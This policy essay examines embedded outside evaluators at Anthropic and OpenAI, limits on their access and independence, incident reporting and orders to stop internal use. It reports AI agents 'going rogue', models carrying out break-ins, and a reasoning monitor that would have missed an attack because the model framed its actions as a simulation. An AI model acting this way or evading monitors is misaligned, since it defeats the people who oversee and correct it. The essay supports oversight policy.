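The EU kept monitoring Bulgaria and Romania after they joined, but backed its reports with little financial or other pressure. In late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began to let outside evaluators work inside their offices. These evaluators can study training and internal use, which tests of a finished model miss. METR had tried a smaller version in February and March, when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risk from AI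 agents working inside the four companies.

In October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had desks and equipment at its offices, with access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators station in banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help attackers or competitors. The company therefore wants outsiders to see the evidence and publish their conclusions. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings. It can require METR to remove certain categories of information, and it decides what falls into those categories.

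METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR had the right to disclose the removal, so readers at least know how much they have to take on trust.

METR also used its access to disagree with Anthropic. In August, Anthropic published a report on the risks of automating its research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Someone who had read only Anthropic's report could not have reached that conclusion.

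OpenAI's arrangement is narrower. In November it named four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of trial-and-error training, and Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to subvert the company's controls. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's internal tests detect behaviour such as deception.

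Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee-like access" in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the scheme but agrees that it falls short of Altman's promise.

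Under a particularly restrictive term that Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal. So if an employee told Apollo about a hidden danger in order to warn the public, the public might learn only that OpenAI had declined to confirm an unspecified finding.

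In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison with bank examiners, arguing that METR has too few people and too many friends in AI companies, and that Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority whenever it likes. The staffing objection has some merit, since the work on Anthropic's research took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people over eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny. But the lack of authority is more serious. A bank examiner works for an agency that can restrict or close the bank, whereas METR can only publish its findings, and a developer that disliked them could end the arrangement.

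A law could fix this by giving evaluators a right to stay and a duty to report serious dangers to an agency with the power to act. It would also have to settle who pays them. METR took no payment from Anthropic for the October assessment apart from free use of Anthropic's models. Another of Anthropic's partners is the consulting firm Accenture. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building this capacity. A firm with such a large joint project may find it harder to criticise its partner. Anthropic plans to publish a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support the evaluators' funding, access and independence.

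### Incident reports and orders to stop

Accident reports let a regulator act on problems that the tests missed. OpenAI began publishing such reports voluntarily in September, starting with six incidents (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). It also introduced a process for reporting safety problems internally (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). In October it disclosed four more incidents, including two that it rated critical but had not discovered or disclosed until months after they happened (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*).

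A legal deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident gives the company no reason to look for one, so it would not solve this. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records of its models' activity and missed one of the four break-ins. It found that one, which dated from January, only in August, while gathering records for METR. It then searched about 481 million records and found no others as serious.

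Automatic monitoring can also fail. One of Anthropic's new monitors, which reads a model's reasoning after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 attack because it treated the model's talk of a simulation as evidence that nobody was at risk. The company's live monitors, which block dangerous actions, caught such behaviour reliably. A useful reporting law would require developers to keep these records, search them regularly and let outside evaluators check the search.

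Reports are of limited use unless an official can act on them. The EU's AI Office can already order a model's withdrawal from the market, and the FRONTIER Act would extend such orders to internal use. An order to stop internal use is harder to enforce because no customer would notice if the company ignored it. Evaluators already working at the company could confirm that it had shut the model down.
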